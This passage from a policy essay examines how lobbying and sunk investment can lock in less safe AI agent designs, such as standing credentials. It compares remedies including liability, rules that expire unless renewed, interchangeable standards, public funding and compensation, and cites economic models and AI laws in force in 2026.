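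Callander and Li use FM radio as an example. In the 1930s the incumbent broadcaster RCA told American regulators that FM would interfere with AM stations and television. The regulators couldn't test the claim and restricted FM, which delayed it by well over a decade. Similarly, an AI vendor that earns its money from standing access could warn that temporary credentials would cause outages at thousands of companies. A start-up selling temporary credentials would deny this whether or not it was true.

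The model leaves out hard evidence, however. A regulator with a laboratory could run both kinds of agent on the same dummy accounts and count the failures. This would show which kind fails more often in the test, without relying on either firm's word.

Callander suggests two ways to keep the industry from overpowering its regulators. One is for legislators to shield the regulators by giving an independent agency authority over AI before the industry gets stronger. In the United States, undoing that decision would usually take 60 votes in the Senate, which gives the agency some protection. Callander thinks finance might look different today if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the malpractice of the 2000s. An easier version is to give one existing agency clear responsibility for AI, so that firms can't choose the most lenient one.

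An agency that deals with a single industry is also an obvious target for capture, as Callander recognises. The 60-vote rule that would protect the agency once it exists makes it hard to create.

Callander's other remedy is to shape the industry so that money, jobs and public sympathy aren't concentrated in the same firms. Regulators might keep the companies with the most cash separate from those with many employees and a popular message. They could also take this into account when deciding whether to regulate model developers or the firms that build applications. He hopes that firms in a divided industry would lobby against each other and reveal useful information in the process.

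This hope seems to conflict with Callander and Li's result that competition makes firms' advice worse, but both can be right if rivals supply different kinds of information. A regulator learns little from a competitor's claim that its own product is safe, but it can check a competitor's demonstration of how to steal files through another firm's agent. Separately owned firms can still form alliances. For example, a model developer and an application vendor that both profit from unattended tasks can join the same trade association.

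### Liability

Liability makes firms pay for harm after it happens. This weakens premise 3, that firms come to depend on the less safe configuration, because they would lose less profit by switching. Firms that expect liability from the start also have a reason to choose more carefully, which weakens premise 1.

In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans compares liability with three other instruments. In his model, regulators have learned that path A is harmful, while path B may or may not be. He ranks the instruments as follows, from worst to best, though some can tie:

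1. A ban on research into A, which leaves the existing harmful version on sale.
2. A ban on using A, which removes that version but also any reason to improve it.
3. A tax on A equal to its harm, which allows people to use A if it becomes good enough to outweigh the harm.
4. Liability for harm on either path.

Liability does better than the tax because it also covers harm that nobody has discovered yet. Suppose each quality step is worth 1, the harm is 1.5, both paths have advanced two steps, and B has a 30 per cent chance of being as harmful as A. Under the tax, 20 per cent of industries use A. Under liability, users of B allow for the damages they might have to pay, so about 24 per cent of industries use A, which is the best share for society. The improvement is small here but would be larger if B were more likely to be harmful.

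Bans do badly in Gans's model partly because society can sometimes protect itself by improving the leading path instead of spreading its research. He accepts that the case for a ban is stronger if the harm is so large that no foreseeable improvement could outweigh it. In the first version of the paper, he found that instruments applied after the harm, particularly liability, beat early restrictions in "most" scenarios, but he changed this to "many" in the revised abstract.

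The ranking depends on courts tracing harm to its source, which is doubtful for leaks through AI agents. The hypothetical vendor would switch only if it expected more than $8.8 million a year in avoidable claims. If its agents do $10 million of avoidable damage a year but victims can trace only a tenth of it, the vendor can expect claims of $1 million. To change its decision, courts would have to award almost nine times the actual damage in the cases that are traced. Gans also shows that liability weakens when damages exceed what a firm can pay. In his model, users can switch paths freely in every period. If customers are entrenched, a verdict may come after q has collapsed.

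Liability must fall on a party that can prevent the harm, as the 2015 liability shift for American payment cards illustrated. If only the customer can shorten the lifetime of an agent's credentials, suing the vendor won't shorten it unless the vendor responds by changing the default.

Incumbents can turn liability to their advantage because they can afford insurance and lawyers that a start-up can't. They can also pass the risk to customers through contracts, or lobby for protection in return for following an approved procedure. California's new framework for recognising AI auditors may make it easier for audited companies to limit their liability. That would be reasonable if the audits detect dangerous permissions, but a weak audit would limit a company's liability without making its AI safer.

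Some AI laws in force in 2026 use liability. Since January, California's AB 316 has barred companies from arguing in their defense that an AI system acted autonomously. The state's law on companion chatbots lets people sue if a violation injures them.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a necessary safety update, but a breach of privacy alone isn't enough for a claim. The people whose medical letters leaked through an AI agent would have to show another kind of damage, such as a recognised psychological injury, or sue under a different law.

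### Rules that expire unless renewed

An expiry date addresses premise 4, that firms turn their profits into political influence. Blocking a law is usually easier than passing one, and a firm with a permanent exemption only has to block its repeal. If the exemption has an expiry date, the firm has to win a vote to renew it.

If an exemption for agents with standing access lapses every three years unless legislators renew it, and each renewal has a 70 per cent chance of passing, the exemption has only a 24 per cent chance of surviving four votes over twelve years. But a safety rule with the same terms and odds would be just as likely to disappear. What expires is therefore more important than the length of the period. To prevent lock-in, legislators should let permissions and exemptions expire, but keep protections in force until they replace them.

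Incumbents will ask for expiry dates on safety rules, which they can present as a precaution against outdated regulation, and then let the rules lapse. Even a temporary exemption gives them time to invest in the configuration it protects. In Coate and Morris's model, that investment increases what they would pay for renewal. A short first exemption would help because it would end before firms had invested much.

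Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, which requires some businesses to disclose their use of generative AI, took effect in May 2024 and was due to expire a year later. Legislators extended it to July 2027 and narrowed its disclosure duties in the same session. The expiry date forced a review that weakened the law, though the review may also have removed notices that nobody found useful.

Some exemptions in the EU's AI Act expire, but the one for hiring systems sold to private companies has no end date. Adding one would remove much of the vendor's reason to avoid a redesign.

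### Interchangeable technical standards

A technical standard makes products interchangeable if customers can replace one with another and keep the rest of their setup. Such a standard undermines premise 2, because connectors and trained staff can't give a configuration a growing lead if they work equally well with its rival.

In the earlier example based on Arthur's model, the charge needed to steer everyone to B rose with A's lead. If a standard makes the two options fully compatible, everyone benefits from all earlier adopters of either option, and a charge of just over 2 is enough however many people already use A. Without a charge, the half who prefer A will still choose it, because a standard doesn't make them care about harm to outsiders.

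The standard has to cover whatever makes the product less safe. For the hypothetical agent, that is its permissions, not its language model, so a useful standard would let any connector request, renew and revoke temporary credentials in the same way.

Incumbents can use their seats on standards committees to make their own approach the standard. They might also agree to a safer method but keep it optional, so that their old products still qualify. O'Keefe and colleagues add that many standards cost hundreds of dollars each to read, which makes it harder for outsiders to scrutinise them. But standards bodies can usually update a standard faster than legislators can change a law, and American antitrust law gives companies some protection when they cooperate on genuine standards.

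The AI Act uses technical standards mainly as a way to prove compliance. If a company follows an officially recognised European standard, its system is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The company may use another method if it can show that the method works, which leaves some room for safer designs that the standards committee didn't foresee. The Act's main duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so companies have had little need to use this route.

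The EU's Data Act comes closer to interchangeability. Since September 2025 it has required cloud providers to remove obstacles to switching. It isn't specifically an AI law, and it makes a cloud service easier to leave without requiring its replacement to be safer.

### Public funding for a safer alternative

Public funding also works against premise 2 by helping the lagging configuration catch up. It is particularly useful when the safer alternative doesn't work well enough yet, because a ban would then force people to give up something useful. For example, governments could have paid for research on CFC substitutes before the Montreal Protocol created a market for them.

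Funding can also pay customers to choose B. In the example where A led by 30, if both products already sell at cost, a subsidy of slightly more than 3 per adopter would persuade the next 1,000 adopters to choose B. Taxpayers would spend about 3,000 to prevent 5,000 of harm. B would then have more users when later customers choose, so the subsidy might not have to continue.

But governments are not especially good at choosing technologies. American naval funding gave the light-water reactor its lead. Genus and Stirling draw on Collingridge's work to argue that governments should preserve several alternatives and avoid lavish support for any one of them.

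Incumbents are well placed to win the grants because they have the computing power and staff, and can relabel already planned work as safety research. An incumbent could also develop a safer design with public money and then leave it unused, as DuPont left its early CFC substitutes while CFCs still sold well. The government could make this harder by requiring grant recipients to let other firms use the results, and by paying part of the money only when customers are using the safer product.

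California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes a modest start on public funding. Besides regulating developers of the most capable models, it sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, including work on safe AI. The cluster depends on legislators funding it. Cheap computing would help academics test designs that companies ignore, but the law doesn't reserve the cluster for developing alternatives to any particular less safe configuration.

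### Compensation for those who lose

A government could pay the vendors to switch instead of fighting them. This weakens premise 4 by removing their reason to lobby. When a switch benefits society overall, its gains are by definition large enough to compensate everyone who loses from it.

But the losers may not believe the promise. *Protection as a Commitment Problem* (Davis, 2019) studies this problem in trade policy. A government could usually help an industry threatened by imports more cheaply with payments than with tariffs. But once the tariffs are gone, the industry shrinks and loses members and money, while the firms that gain from trade become stronger, so the government has less reason to keep paying. The industry foresees this and lobbies for tariffs instead, even though permanent payments would have been better for both sides.

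Compensation can still work in Davis's model if the government can pay and protection is expensive to obtain, or if the industry expects to keep most of its influence. Even short-term payments may be enough.

AI vendors may be easier to compensate than a dying industry. The invented vendor would lose $44 million over five years, including $28 million in the first year, when it rebuilds its product and its customers' overnight jobs fail. A government could cover the first-year loss almost immediately, so the vendor would have to trust the government only for the remaining $16 million, paid at $4 million a year. The vendor would also stay in business and could complain loudly if the payments stopped.

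Its customers are harder to deal with, because a company that dismissed its payment clerks would have to hire new ones, and there may be thousands of such companies, each with different losses.

Incumbents could exploit compensation by exaggerating their costs, which they know much better than the government does. Firms that expect to be paid for giving up dangerous configurations also have less reason to avoid adopting them. A government can limit this by compensating only for products sold before a fixed date, and by paying only after an inspector has confirmed the change.

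No AI law in force in 2026 appears to pay firms for abandoning a less safe configuration. The AI Act's exemptions for existing systems are a kind of compensation, since they spare vendors the cost of complying with new rules. But the exemptions let the old systems continue, so the public still bears their risks and doesn't get safer products. Paying firms to replace those systems would at least get them replaced.

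### When the early rule is the poor standard

A rule introduced to prevent lock-in can itself become locked in. In the first example, early restriction prevents all the harm. If it prevented only 40 per cent, restricting now would cost 20 and leave an expected harm of 18, for a total of 38, compared with 30 for doing nothing. An early rule in this example has to prevent more than two thirds of the harm to be better than doing nothing.

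Coate and Morris's argument about sunk investment applies to companies that profit from a safety rule as well as to those that profit from a permissive one. Suppose a government had reacted to the first AI agents by requiring a person to approve every action. Developers would have built approval screens, and consultants would have trained staff to use them. Once people had stopped reading the requests, running agents in a sandbox might have been both safer and more convenient. But running them there without approvals would have been illegal, and the firms selling approval software would have had good reason to keep it illegal.

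In the case of leaded petrol, Robert Kehoe, the leading American authority on lead exposure from the 1930s and medical adviser to the Ethyl company, helped establish a threshold below which people considered lead safe. Genus and Stirling report that the threshold was wrong and use the case to show what can happen when a few experts dominate a field. They suggest that regulators should expect disagreement among experts and should give critics better access to funding and evidence.

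Numerical thresholds in AI laws could also become outdated. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers may learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, and harmless models may exceed the threshold. The Act therefore lets the European Commission change the threshold without a new law, which makes the rule easier to correct while keeping the protection in place. This power lasts five years and renews automatically each time unless Parliament or the member states object.

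Another safeguard is to regulate the result and let vendors choose the method. A rule could require that someone who takes over an agent can't reach files outside its current task. Vendors could comply with temporary credentials, a sandbox or a method not yet invented. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly want standards that require a continuing effort to find and fix dangers, so that a company can't claim to be safe merely because it completed a checklist.

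Rules that limit what an intruder could reach are harder to enforce than a fixed limit on how long a credential lasts. An inspector can read an expiry time in a settings file, but has to attack the system to find out what an intruder could reach. A government could accept short-lived credentials automatically and accept any other method that passes an independent test. Small vendors could then comply cheaply, while a vendor with a better method would have to pay for the test.
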